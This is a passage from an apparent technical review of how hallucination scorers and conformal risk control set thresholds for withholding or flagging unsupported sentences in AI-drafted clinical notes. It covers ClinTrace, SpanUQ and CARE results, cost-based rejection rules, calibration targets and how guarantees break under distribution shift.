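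Another published result is inconsistent with the overall faithfulness rates. Yan and colleagues divide the sentences by whether ClinTrace cited the right source, and report that 63% of correctly cited HuatuoGPT sentences were faithful, against 42% of the others. For Qwen3-8B, the figures are 58% and 42%. But Qwen3-8B's overall faithfulness is 62.2%, and an overall rate cannot be higher than the rates in both groups. The two analyses may have used different sentences or labels. Until this discrepancy is explained, the link between correct citation and faithfulness is weaker evidence for the method than the curve is.

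### The same shape with human labels

The curve also starts steeply and then flattens outside medicine. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to estimate the uncertainty of each claim in Qwen3-14B's answers from Qwen's internal states. Most of the questions were about general knowledge. For the test, five people judged whether 2,000 sampled claims were factually correct, so the labels don't show whether a source supported them.

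| Coverage | Error rate, SpanUQ | Error rate, token entropy | Error rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 80% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 18.6% |
| 60% | 7.9% | 13.1% | 18.6% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 11.8% | 18.6% |

Token entropy is a simpler measure, based on how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Subtraction gives the error rate among the claims removed at each SpanUQ cut, as it did for ClinTrace. About 51% of the claims in the lowest-ranked fifth were wrong, compared with 18% in the second-lowest fifth and 11% in the third. Removing the lowest fifth eliminated 55% of all errors.

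Faithfulness may level off in both systems because some errors rank near the top, mixed in with correct statements, so withholding more text does little to remove them. Zhang and colleagues trained SpanUQ to predict where repeated answers from the same model would contradict one another, so a mistake that the model makes every time can rank among the safest claims. ClinTrace can likewise give a high score to a sentence that misreads the right passage.

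### Why Qwen3-8B's curve dips

Qwen3-8B's drafts start from nearly the same baseline as HuatuoGPT's, but withholding improves them very little. Faithfulness settles at 64% to 65% when coverage is 40% or more. If it is 64.5% at 40% coverage, then 61% of the roughly 2,000 withheld sentences must be supported, so the sentences sent to clinicians would be hardly worse than the ones kept.

Below 20% coverage, faithfulness falls under the 62.2% baseline. The highest-scoring sentences are therefore less likely to be supported than an average sentence, when they should be more likely.

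Section headers may partly explain the dip, although Yan and colleagues do not test this. A small number of high-scoring "IMPRESSION:" lines, like those the judge labelled unsupported in the published radiology examples, would be enough to cause it. The top 20% of Qwen3-8B's ranking contains 674 sentences. If 30 of them were headers labelled unsupported and 65% of the others were supported, faithfulness would be 62.1%, just below the baseline. At 10% coverage, 15 headers would have the same effect.

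This explanation is uncertain for two reasons. The scores in the examples are averages over each sentence's tokens, but Yan and colleagues used the highest token score for Qwen3-8B's main result, and headings might rank differently by that measure. Chance could also produce a small dip, since at 10% coverage the curve is based on about 337 sentences and has a 95% margin of error of roughly five percentage points. Removing the headings and redrawing the curve would be an easy test, and would give a fairer estimate of the method because headings such as "IMPRESSION" don't need a clinician's review.

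Attention scores may still be useful for withholding a small number of Qwen3-8B's sentences. Of the 20 sentences with the lowest attention scores, 15 were unfaithful, compared with 10 of the 20 with the lowest embedding similarity, even though embedding similarity has the better AUROC on this model. Twenty sentences are too few to establish that attention is better here, but a scorer that is worse overall can be better when very few sentences are withheld.

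### Starting from a better draft

CARE's results on ACI-Bench come from much more faithful drafts, and the arithmetic looks very different. Take 1,000 sentences from these notes. At the reported rate of 4.4%, 44 of them are hallucinations. CARE flags 13.7%, or 137 sentences, and catches 87.5% of the hallucinations, or about 38.5. So

flag precision = 38.5 / 137 = 28%.

The other 98 or 99 flagged sentences are supported. Only five or six of the 863 unflagged sentences are hallucinations, so withholding the flagged sentences raises faithfulness from 95.6% to about 99.4%.

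CARE's gain is 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for ClinTrace's 20% cut on HuatuoGPT. But CARE catches 87.5% of the unsupported sentences, while ClinTrace catches 43%. A gain in percentage points is hard to interpret without the baseline, because poor drafts leave more room for improvement.

The same calculation works for the other datasets that Bedi and colleagues tested. The results are approximate because they combine rounded averages from 100 random splits.

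| Dataset | Faithfulness before flagging | Coverage | Faithfulness of unflagged text | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | 95.6% | 86.3% | 99.4% | 28% |
| MIMIC-BHC | 93.9% | 86.5% | 99.0% | 39% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 93.4% | 75.6% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Priv-DS | 91.5% | 77.4% | 99.4% | 36% |
| SumPubMed | 95.6% | 92.3% | 99.3% | 49% |

These rates are much higher than any point on ClinTrace's curve. On MIMIC-CXR, Llama-3.3-70B's impressions are 93.4% faithful with nothing withheld, while the best 40% of HuatuoGPT's sentences are 80.4% faithful. The comparison is approximate because the labels and the mix of documents differ, but a hospital with drafts as poor as HuatuoGPT's would probably gain more from changing the drafting model than from withholding sentences.

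### Why better drafts mean more false alarms

A better drafting model makes fewer errors for the flags to find, while most of the false alarms remain. Let π be the share of sentences that are hallucinations, r the share of hallucinations that the system flags, and f the share of supported sentences that it flags by mistake. Then

flag precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For CARE on ACI-Bench, the hallucination rate π is 4.4%, recall r is 87.5%, and the false-positive rate f works out at 10.3%. If the hallucination rate fell to 1.47%, the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, and r and f stayed the same, the scorer would flag 114 of 1,000 sentences, of which 13 would be hallucinations. Precision would drop to 11%, so a clinician would have to check about nine flags to find one error. With HuatuoGPT's 38.3% rate of unsupported sentences, the same scorer would flag 399 of 1,000 sentences, and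 about 84% of those flags would be correct.

Low precision can therefore be a sign of good drafts. On ACI-Bench, 28% of flagged sentences are hallucinations, more than six times the 4.4% rate among all sentences. In the lowest-ranked fifth of HuatuoGPT's sentences, 82% are unsupported, but that is only about twice the overall rate. Clinicians will still mainly notice that most of CARE's flags are unnecessary.

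The false alarm rate can also rise when the drafting model changes. To meet the same target risk on GPT-5's ACI-Bench notes, CARE flagged 62.0% of the sentences and caught 99.0% of the hallucinations. Bedi and colleagues don't give the hallucination rate for these notes in their comparison of drafting models. Even if it were as high as 4.4%, only about 7% of the flagged sentences would be hallucinations, and the share would be lower if GPT-5 hallucinates less than Llama. GPT-5 also labeled its own notes in that test. The equivalent estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes, which Gemini did not label itself, is 11%.

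The baseline depends on the labeller as well as the drafts. *Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026) describes an experiment with hospital summaries from four open models. One AI judge labelled 93.4% of the summaries problematic, another labelled 10.5% problematic, and two physicians labelled 59.5% of a sample of 200 problematic. These rates are for whole summaries, so they are not comparable with the sentence rates above. They give baselines of 6.6%, 89.5% and 40.5%, which even a perfect reliability score would raise to 8%, 100% and 51% at 80% coverage. The experiment's own reliability score had an AUROC of 0.846 against the stricter AI judge and 0.695 against the physicians.

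### Severity, importance and lost content

Every unsupported statement has the same effect on F(c), however serious the error. Both correctly flagged sentences in CARE's heart failure note were fairly minor, but flagging an invented drug dose instead of one of them would have improved the curve by the same amount.

Hallucinations vary widely in severity. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found that individual errors in summaries of 100 visits had a low potential for harm on average, while Asgari and colleagues rated 44% of hallucinations as major. An average can be low even when a few errors are dangerous. A score that catches the many harmless errors but misses those few would still produce a good-looking curve of faithfulness against coverage.

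One solution is to weight each unsupported statement by the harm it could cause, then plot the share of total harm left in the retained text. Bedi and colleagues note that CARE could use severity weights, but they used none because their datasets lack clinically validated ones. Weights would also give clinicians something new to disagree about, such as how much worse a wrong dose is than a wrong follow-up date.

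Another solution is to count only the statements that matter most. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this for answers to medical questions. Coverage is the share of critical claims the system keeps, and risk is the share of kept claims that lack support. On the test set, a simple threshold and a more elaborate selection method both kept 95.9% of the critical claims, but 4.9% of the claims kept by the threshold were unsupported, compared with 2.6% for the other method. Harmless headings would not affect a curve based on these measures. However, someone has to decide which claims are critical, and this comparison relied on approximate labels.

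Coverage also doesn't reflect the importance of the withheld text. Withholding the heading "IMPRESSION:" lowers coverage as much as withholding the diagnosis beneath it, and a sentence listing six drugs counts the same as one giving the patient's age. The curve would be the same whether the 108 supported sentences in HuatuoGPT's lowest fifth were mostly padding or included the main findings.

A pooled curve also doesn't show how the removed sentences are distributed across patients. At 80% coverage, every draft might lose a fifth of its sentences, or one draft in five might lose everything. The problem is extreme when whole responses are scored, because an answer with every claim removed has no unsupported claims and counts as fully supported. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), filtering left GPT-6 Luna with a non-empty answer to only 17.23% of the questions in one set, so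 at least 82.77% of its responses counted as fully supported, even if every remaining answer was wrong. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends reporting any such figure together with how many claims and how many non-empty answers remain. For clinical drafts, the equivalent would be the number of notes that lose a whole section, such as the medication list or the plan.

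## Choosing the threshold

Each point on a curve of faithfulness against coverage corresponds to one threshold, and a hospital has to choose one before using the system. It can fix the amount of checking it is willing to do, weigh the effort of a check against the harm of a missed error, use a conventional value such as 0.5, or calibrate the threshold on labelled local documents. Only calibration sets a limit on missed errors in advance, and that limit holds only on average.

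### A fixed review budget

The simplest rule is to withhold a fixed share of statements, such as the lowest-scoring 20%. It needs no labels, and the workload is predictable. In an ACI-Bench note of about 27 sentences, 20% is five sentences, which a clinician can check in under a minute at ten seconds each.

But a budget sets no limit on the errors that remain. After the 20% cut to HuatuoGPT's drafts, 27% of the retained sentences were still not fully supported. The share of sentences that needs checking also varies widely. To meet the same target risk, Bedi and colleagues had to flag 7.7% of sentences in SumPubMed and 62.0% in GPT-5's ACI-Bench notes. A 20% budget would flag more sentences than necessary in the first case and far too few in the second.

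The system can flag the lowest 20% of sentences in each draft or the lowest 20% across many drafts. If it flags by draft, a 27-sentence note gets five flags whether it has no errors or eight fabrications. If it pools the drafts, as in the ClinTrace curve, worse drafts get more flags, but clinicians can't predict how long a particular note will take to review.

A cap on the number of flagged sentences works better than a quota because it lets the system flag fewer when few look doubtful. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes one such method, Pietraszek's bounded abstention, which minimises the total cost of errors while keeping the share of rejected cases below a limit.

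Tied scores are a practical problem when setting a budget. In CARE's heart failure note, six of the 33 sentences score below 1.00 and the other 27 all score exactly 1.00. A budget of six sentences works well, but with a budget of ten, the system would have to pick the last four arbitrarily.

### The cost of a check and the cost of a miss

Chow's rule, introduced earlier for printed characters, derives the threshold from costs. Let r be the cost of checking a statement, m the cost of an unsupported statement that gets through, and p the probability that the statement is supported. Keeping the statement costs (1 − p)m on average, and checking it costs r. It is therefore worth withholding when (1 − p)m is greater than r, or

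p < 1 − r/m.

If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a check, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The system keeps a statement with a 97% chance of being supported, because the expected loss from keeping it is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 checks. It withholds a statement with a 90% chance, because the expected loss would be two checks.

The formula assumes that a clinician who checks an unsupported statement always catches the error. If clinicians caught only half of these errors, a check would be worth half as much, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 2/20 = 0.90.

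It is hard to decide how much worse a missed error is than an extra check by a clinician. If a check takes ten seconds, a ratio of 1 to 20 makes a missed error equivalent to 200 seconds of the clinician's time. That may be reasonable for a wrong follow-up date, but it is far too little for an invented drug dose. A ratio of 1 to 1,000 raises the threshold to 0.999, but few scores are reliable enough to show that a statement is 99.9% likely to be supported.

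The formula also shows how bad a missed error must be, relative to a check, to justify a given cut. In the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's sentences, 18% were supported, compared with 60% in the next fifth. If all sentences within a group are equally likely to be supported, withholding the first group and keeping the second makes sense only when a missed error is between 1.2 and 2.5 times as bad as a check. Even among the 1,200 highest-scoring sentences, only 80% were supported, so the rule would send every sentence to a clinician if a missed error were more than about five times as bad as a check. The labels count harmless headings and partly supported sentences as unsupported, so the average miss in these drafts may do little harm. Still, it is hard to justify a 20% cut on drafts this poor just by weighing missed errors against checks.

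Raw attention scores can't be used for p because they are shares of attention, not probabilities. In the PCOS example, the fully supported sentence scored 0.027, so a threshold of 0.95 would withhold it and everything else.

Developers can convert such scores into probabilities by using labelled documents to measure how often statements with similar scores are supported. But the conversion for attention scores would probably differ between early and late sentences, and between radiology reports and dialogues. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

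The probability estimates don't have to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If a rejection is 0.2 times as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8, and the machine accepts an answer whether its probability of being correct is 0.88 or 0.96. But at a threshold of 0.95, the estimates have to be good near the top of the scale, where CARE's vote averages can mislead because some hallucinations score 1.00.

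### Default and F1-optimal thresholds

Many detectors come with a default threshold of 0.5. Bedi and colleagues tested this default on seven combinations of dataset and scorer, using the 15% target. A miss here is a document with at least one unflagged hallucination.

| Dataset | Scorer | Documents with a miss, default | Documents with a miss, calibrated | Sentences flagged, default → calibrated |
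|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | GPT-5-mini | 18.3% | 12.2% | 11.7% → 13.7% |
| ACI-Bench | Entailment model | 18.8% | 15.9% | 43% → 48% |
| ACI-Bench | AlignScore | 19.6% | 14.8% | 56% → 66% |
| MIMIC-BHC | GPT-5-mini | 16.7% | 12.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | 5.7% | 24% → 24% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Entailment model | 6.1% | 13.6% | 58% → 40% |
| MIMIC-CXR | AlignScore | 15.8% | 15.0% | 33% → 35% |

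The default threshold missed the target in five of the seven settings. It met the target in the other two, where it needed no change for GPT-5-mini but made the entailment model flag 58% of sentences when 40% would have been enough. Without labels, a hospital can't tell whether a default is too strict or too lax.

A team with labels might instead choose the threshold with the highest F1 for finding hallucinations. This method is common in research, but it did worse. Across five datasets, three scorers and the two kinds of error CARE looks for (hallucinations and omissions), F1-optimal thresholds exceeded the target in 22 of 30 settings, including 9 of the 15 hallucination settings. The worst results were on Priv-DS, where the AlignScore threshold missed at least one error in 71.3% of documents and the entailment threshold did so in 67.1%.

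F1 performs badly here because it gives precision as much weight as recall, and precision is low when hallucinations are rare. About 85 of every 1,000 Priv-DS sentences are hallucinations. To meet the 15% target, the entailment model has to flag 742 of the 1,000 sentences, catching about 81 hallucinations, for an F1 of 2 × 81 / (742 + 85) = 0.20. If a lower threshold flagged 100 sentences and caught 30 hallucinations, its F1 would be 2 × 30 / (100 + 85) = 0.32. Choosing the threshold by F1 would therefore select the lower one, even though it misses 55 hallucinations.

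### Conformal factuality

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to set a limit on how often a system will be wrong, without assuming that its scores are probabilities. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to deleting claims from a language model's answer. Their method takes n labelled answers and works as follows:

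1. Split each answer into claims and score them.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is correct. This is just above the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim.
3. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below that threshold.

The chance that all the claims left in a new answer are correct is then at least 1 − α. With 50 labelled answers and α = 0.20, the position is 51 × 0.80 = 40.8, which rounds up to 41. Nine of the 50 answers would still contain a wrong claim at that threshold.

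Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections: biographies, search-engine questions and mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Their best scorer counted how often each claim reappeared in five alternative answers. For the biographies, the share of answers with no wrong claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method deleted around half of the claims. For each of the other two collections, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method deleted about a quarter of the claims from the search answers and about a tenth from the mathematics answers.

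A high score threshold can also leave an answer that is correct but useless, and even an empty answer satisfies the guarantee. Later work tries to keep more of the text usable. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) selects claims that are both correct and coherent together, which matters when one step depends on another. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates which answers the model produces, and reports more useful output than deleting claims afterwards, especially when claims depend on one another.

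### CARE's rule for flagging hallucinations

CARE limits the same kind of failure but flags sentences where Mohri and Hashimoto delete claims. It uses a more general method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which can limit the average of many kinds of loss. For a threshold λ, CARE flags every sentence with a support score of λ or less. A document's loss is then

L(λ) = 1 if at least one hallucinated sentence is unflagged, and 0 otherwise.

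The rule adds up the losses over n labelled calibration documents and takes the smallest λ for which

(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The smallest threshold gives the fewest flags. With 99 documents and α = 0.10, the total loss plus one can be at most 10, so at most nine of the documents may contain an unflagged hallucination. Suppose those 99 notes gave these invented results:

| Threshold λ | Notes with an unflagged hallucination | (Total loss + 1) / 100 |
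|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The rule would set the threshold at 0.8. This would leave eight failures, one fewer than the limit of nine, because the scores come in steps of 0.1 and no threshold gives exactly nine. For α = 0.15, the limit would be 14 failures and the threshold 0.7. For α = 0.05, the limit would be four failures, and only a threshold of 1.0 would meet it, which would mean flagging every sentence.

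The rule works because the next note can be treated as if it were shuffled in with the 99 labelled ones, so that each of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one. If all 100 outcomes were known, CARE could choose the smallest threshold with at most ten failures, and the new note would have at most a 10% chance of being one of them. The new note's outcome is unknown, so CARE counts it as a failure. This can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold can only reduce failures.

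The argument holds only if the new note comes from the same population as the calibration notes. There must also be enough calibration notes, because even with no failures, 1/(n + 1) must be no more than α. A 15% target therefore needs at least six notes, and a 5% target at least 19.

The guarantee is an average over both the new document and the calibration documents that happened to be in the sample, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A hospital calibrates on only one sample, so its true failure rate may be above or below the target. With 99 documents, a 10% target and no tied scores, the true rate would vary around 10% from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a rate of 13% would be unremarkable. With 19 documents, the standard deviation would be more than six points. Mohri and Hashimoto saw a standard deviation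 of about nine points when they calibrated on half of their 50 answers and tested on the other half, though some of that variation came from the small test sets.

### Results on documents not used for calibration

In each of their 100 random splits, Bedi and colleagues calibrated on 70% of the documents and tested on the rest. These are the results for α = 0.15, with GPT-5-mini as the scorer. The thresholds come from one representative split, and the other figures are averages over all 100.

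| Dataset | Threshold | Documents with a miss | Flags per document | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | 0.70 | 12.2% | 3.7 | 87.5% |
| MIMIC-BHC | 0.60 | 12.5% | 2.3 | 85.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50 | 5.7% | 1.2 | 82.9% |
| Priv-DS | 0.80 | 12.8% | 8.1 | 94.9% |
| SumPubMed | 0.50 | 6.8% | 1.0 | 86.2% |

The average miss rate is below the target on every dataset. At a miss rate of 12.2%, a clinician who signs 20 notes a day would still get two or three notes a day with a hallucination that CARE did not flag.

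Priv-DS has the highest miss rate even though CARE caught the largest share of its hallucinations. Its discharge summaries have about 36 sentences and average three hallucinations each, so catching 95% leaves about one missed hallucination for every six or seven documents. The same target is much easier to meet for short documents. If errors were spread at random, about 29% of five-sentence MIMIC-CXR impressions and about 70% of ACI-Bench notes would contain a hallucination before any flagging. Meeting a 15% target would require cutting the first figure by about half and the second by nearly four-fifths.

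These miss rates depend on GPT-5's labels. Bedi and colleagues also tested the same thresholds against the two clinicians' labels for 46 documents. CARE flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinations that the clinicians marked, counting each clinician's labels separately. It missed at least one hallucination in 11% of documents by one clinician's labels and 9% by the other's. Among the 15 ACI-Bench notes, three (20%) had a miss by one clinician's labels and four (27%) by the other's. Fifteen notes are too few to show that the true rate is above the target, and most of the 46 documents had been used for calibration. The ACI-Bench figures are still a reason to calibrate on clinicians' labels where possible.

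### How much work a lower target costs

Bedi and colleagues also varied α from 0.05 to 0.50. A lower α meant more flags, and the average miss rate stayed at or below the target throughout.

Comparing the calibrated thresholds with the defaults shows roughly how much extra checking is needed to lower risk. On ACI-Bench, moving from the default to the calibrated threshold raised the share of flagged sentences from 11.7% to 13.7%, or about 54 extra flags per 100 notes. The number of notes with a miss fell from 18.3 to 12.2 per 100, so clinicians would make about nine extra checks for each additional note without a miss. For MIMIC-BHC, the figure is about ten.

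If missing a hallucination is 20 times as bad as flagging a supported sentence, both changes are worth making. The number of supported sentences flagged for each additional hallucination caught should rise as the target gets stricter, because the remaining hallucinations have high scores, as do many supported sentences. A hospital would learn more by calculating this number at several targets than by debating whether 10% sounds safer than 15%. It should do so on a separate set of labelled documents, since the guarantee assumes that α was fixed before calibration.

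### The heart failure note at different thresholds

CARE's heart failure note comes from the test documents, so it was not used to set the threshold of 0.70. The table lists every sentence that scored below 1.00.

| Content of the sentence | Support score | GPT-5's label |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule a follow-up appointment | 0.00 | Supported |
| Monitor blood pressure and report changes | 0.10 | Unsupported |
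| Monitoring for changes in his condition; he will report concerns | 0.10 | Supported |
| Add carvedilol 25 mg twice daily for blood pressure | 0.50 | Supported |
| Avoid salty foods and keep to a low-sodium diet | 0.50 | Supported |
| A nurse will review his medications with him | 0.50 | Unsupported |

At 0.70, CARE flags all six, including both unsupported sentences, so the note's loss is 0. Any threshold from 0.50 to just under 1.00 gives the same result. At 0.10, CARE would flag three sentences and miss the unsupported sentence about the nurse. The note would count as a failure, just as it would if CARE had missed both unsupported sentences. At 1.00, the clinician would have to check all 33 sentences.

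A budget of six sentences, a default threshold of 0.5 and a cost threshold of 0.95 would all flag the same six sentences. The methods give different results only over many notes, when some hallucinations score 0.6 or 0.8.

The carvedilol sentence scored 0.50, but two other lines in the note give the same drug and dose and scored 1.00. The lower score was therefore probably due to the stated purpose, blood pressure control, and not the prescription. A clinician who sees only the flag might confirm the dose and not check the purpose.

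### Who should set the target

Bedi and colleagues describe α as a measure of clinical risk tolerance. They chose 0.15 as a moderate value for their experiments, not as a clinical recommendation. They suggest a lower value where errors are serious, such as in discharge medication plans, and a higher one where a later reader will check the source.

The supplier of a scribe is badly placed to choose the threshold because it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer flags. Individual clinicians know best how much checking they can do, but patients suffer most of the harm from a missed error. The hospital group responsible for clinical safety should probably decide, and its members should include people who review the drafts. The group should see the miss rate and the number of flags per note before deciding.

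Different readers may also need different labels. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hospital-stay summaries, where a doctor and an administrator may disagree about which details matter. Each can label the same calibration documents and get a separate threshold. The same approach would work for labeling whether statements are supported. A hospital that accepts stock phrases could label them as supported, and the rule would then need fewer flags.

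### A stricter threshold for medication

Medication statements merit separate treatment because allergy status and medication lists were the largest group of errors in the scribe notes that Fox and colleagues examined, and a wrong dose can do immediate harm. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this by letting the cost of rejection, relative to an error, vary by item. A ratio of 1 to 20 for a routine finding and 1 to 200 for a dose would give thresholds of 0.95 and 0.995.

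With CARE's scores, those two thresholds would flag the same sentences because no score falls between 0.9 and 1.0. The next stricter option is to check every medication line, which may be less work than the number of lines suggests. The heart failure note has six lines with a drug and a dose, but they repeat the same two prescriptions three times each, so a clinician would have only two prescriptions to look up.

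A scorer with finer steps could use a separate threshold for medication, calibrated with a loss that counts only missed hallucinations about medication. The target then has to be much lower than for the whole note, because notes with no medication errors count as successes. If four of 99 calibration notes contained such an error, a 5% target would allow all four to go unflagged. A 1% target would allow none, but it requires at least 99 calibration notes. Separate targets can be added together, so 3% for medication and 12% for everything else would keep the average chance of any miss at or below 15%.

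A shared threshold can hide differences between categories. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold on answers about inventions and landmarks together. It met the target overall but was too strict for inventions and too lax for landmarks. Their method, which adjusts the threshold to each prompt, came closer to the target in both categories. It also took a lot of labelled data, 300 answers in each of eight categories. A hospital that wants separate thresholds for medication, examination findings and follow-up plans can expect to label far more notes than for a single threshold.

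The subject of a statement only partly predicts the harm it can do. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, found 19 hallucinations and classed ten as major. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 errors of context. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that the kind of error may matter as much as the subject. Before anyone checks a sentence, a system can recognise that it is about medication but can't determine whether it is a fabrication or an error of context, so the threshold can be set by subject but not by kind of error.

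### Other definitions of failure

CARE's loss is the same for a note with one missed hallucination as for a note with five. Kuwahara and colleagues criticise conformal factuality for this rigidity and argue that users should be able to set a tolerance. Mohri and Hashimoto had already tried a version that requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be correct, and found little improvement.

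A hospital might prefer a target such as "no more than 2% of unflagged sentences are unsupported". CARE's rule doesn't guarantee that target, because withholding a supported sentence can raise the unsupported share of what remains. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that when a loss can rise with the threshold in this way, the method can miss its target by a very large margin.

Two papers from 2026 extend the method to such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can rest on stability, meaning the chosen threshold hardly changes when one document is added or removed. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues start from the strictest threshold and relax it only as long as every threshold tried so far meets the target. In their tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, the share of false claims among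 those retained stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. Their theorem also requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims jumps whenever a claim drops out, so the support for this use is mainly experimental for now.

Weighting errors by severity raises fewer mathematical problems. Bedi and colleagues outline a version that multiplies a document's loss by a weight between 0 and 1. A hospital could then weight some documents more heavily than others, but this would not distinguish a wrong dose from a wrong follow-up date in the same note. To distinguish them, the loss could equal the weight of the most severe unflagged hallucination. Raising the threshold can never increase this loss, so CARE's rule would still apply.

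Suppose a major error has a weight of 1 and a minor one 0.2. With 99 documents and α = 0.10, the total loss can be at most 9. The rule would accept 25 notes with missed errors, five with a major error missed and 20 with only minor ones missed, while the unweighted rule would accept nine. A hospital that introduces weights therefore has to lower α, or it will get fewer flags and more missed errors of both kinds.

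The nearest working example is *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026), in which a system questions a patient and then gives a diagnosis and a list of alternatives. Severity weights, fixed in advance, make leaving out a dangerous alternative add more to the loss than leaving out a mild one. The method then calibrates an upper limit on that loss, which holds with probability at least 1 − α. Clinical drafts could start with a simpler severity scale, such as the two levels, major and minor, that the Japanese team adopted from Asgari and colleagues.

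## When a calibrated threshold stops holding

CARE's calibration rule keeps the chance of an unflagged hallucination at or below α only on average across documents like those used for calibration. Here, a "hallucination" is any statement the labeller marked as unsupported.

Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. A conditional guarantee would keep the risk at or below α for each specialty, each range of note lengths, or even each patient. Bedi and colleagues state that CARE gives no guarantee for a particular document or subgroup. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that no method can give an exact guarantee for every document without assumptions about how the documents are distributed. Guarantees for a few large groups are possible, but they require more labels.

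### What an average can hide

Suppose a clinic produces 1,300 notes in a month and has calibrated its threshold to a 10% target.

| | Notes | With an unflagged hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notes | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Long notes | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| All notes | 1,300 | 130 | 10% |

The clinic meets its target exactly, but a doctor who sees the most complicated patients and writes mainly long notes gets an unflagged hallucination in almost a third of those notes. This can happen even if the score works equally well on every sentence. If 0.8% of sentences are unflagged hallucinations, spread at random, about 4% of five-sentence notes and 30% of 44-sentence notes will contain at least one.

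The average also depends on the mix of notes. If half of the clinic's notes were long, the overall rate would be 17%, even though neither kind of note had become riskier.

Noh and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to medical questions. They deleted doubtful claims using a single threshold, aiming to leave 80% of answers with no false claims. The overall figure was 80%, but it was 84% among the answers with the lowest risk of false claims and 73% among those with the highest, so patients asking the hardest questions would get the least protection from false claims.

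Results for single documents can be much further from the average than results for groups. CARE has a separate pair of thresholds for pointing out source sentences that the draft may have omitted. These are set to limit the average share of a document's omissions that CARE misses. On MIMIC-BHC, CARE missed an average of 10.4% of a document's omissions, but for one document in 20 it missed a third or more. On ACI-Bench, it missed an average of 5.7%, but for one note in 20 it missed at least half.

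### Longer documents and other datasets

Bedi and colleagues broke the assumption that calibration and test documents come from the same population on purpose. They calibrated on the shorter documents in each dataset and tested on the longer ones, then did the reverse. The figures show the percentage of documents with an unflagged hallucination, where the target was 15%.

| Dataset | Calibrated on short, tested on long | Calibrated on long, tested on short | Random split |
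|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| MIMIC-BHC | 14.6% | 10.5% | 12.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 5.2% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Priv-DS | 17.5% | 8.5% | 12.7% |
| SumPubMed | 8.0% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Only Priv-DS, the private set of discharge summaries, exceeded the target. Its 17.5% rate is about twice the rate in the opposite direction, roughly as expected from the arithmetic on long notes. If a hospital has to calibrate on documents of the wrong length, long ones are the safer choice, although clinicians reviewing short documents will probably have to check more flags than necessary.

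The omission thresholds held up better. Bedi and colleagues transferred them between every pair of datasets, and the average share of missed omissions stayed at or below 15% in 19 of 20 cases. In the other case, when they applied the Priv-DS thresholds to MIMIC-BHC, it was 15.5%.

This result offers limited reassurance about the hallucination rule, because the omission rule leaves a much larger safety margin. The omission rule requires 95% confidence that the true risk is within the target, and its observed risk was 2% to 10% on its own datasets. The hallucination rule's observed risk was 12% to 13% on three of the five datasets, and Bedi and colleagues do not report testing its thresholds across datasets. Transferring a threshold could easily fail. For example, a hospital that used the MIMIC-CXR threshold of 0.50 for discharge summaries, where Priv-DS needed 0.80, would leave every hallucination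 scoring 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 unflagged.

### Errors in the calibration labels

A threshold can also be wrong from the start if the labeller misses hallucinations. In the invented calibration set of 99 notes, a threshold of 0.7 left 11 failures, two more than the 10% target allows. If the labeller had missed the hallucinations in two of those notes, the count would have been nine, and the rule would have accepted 0.7 instead of 0.8.

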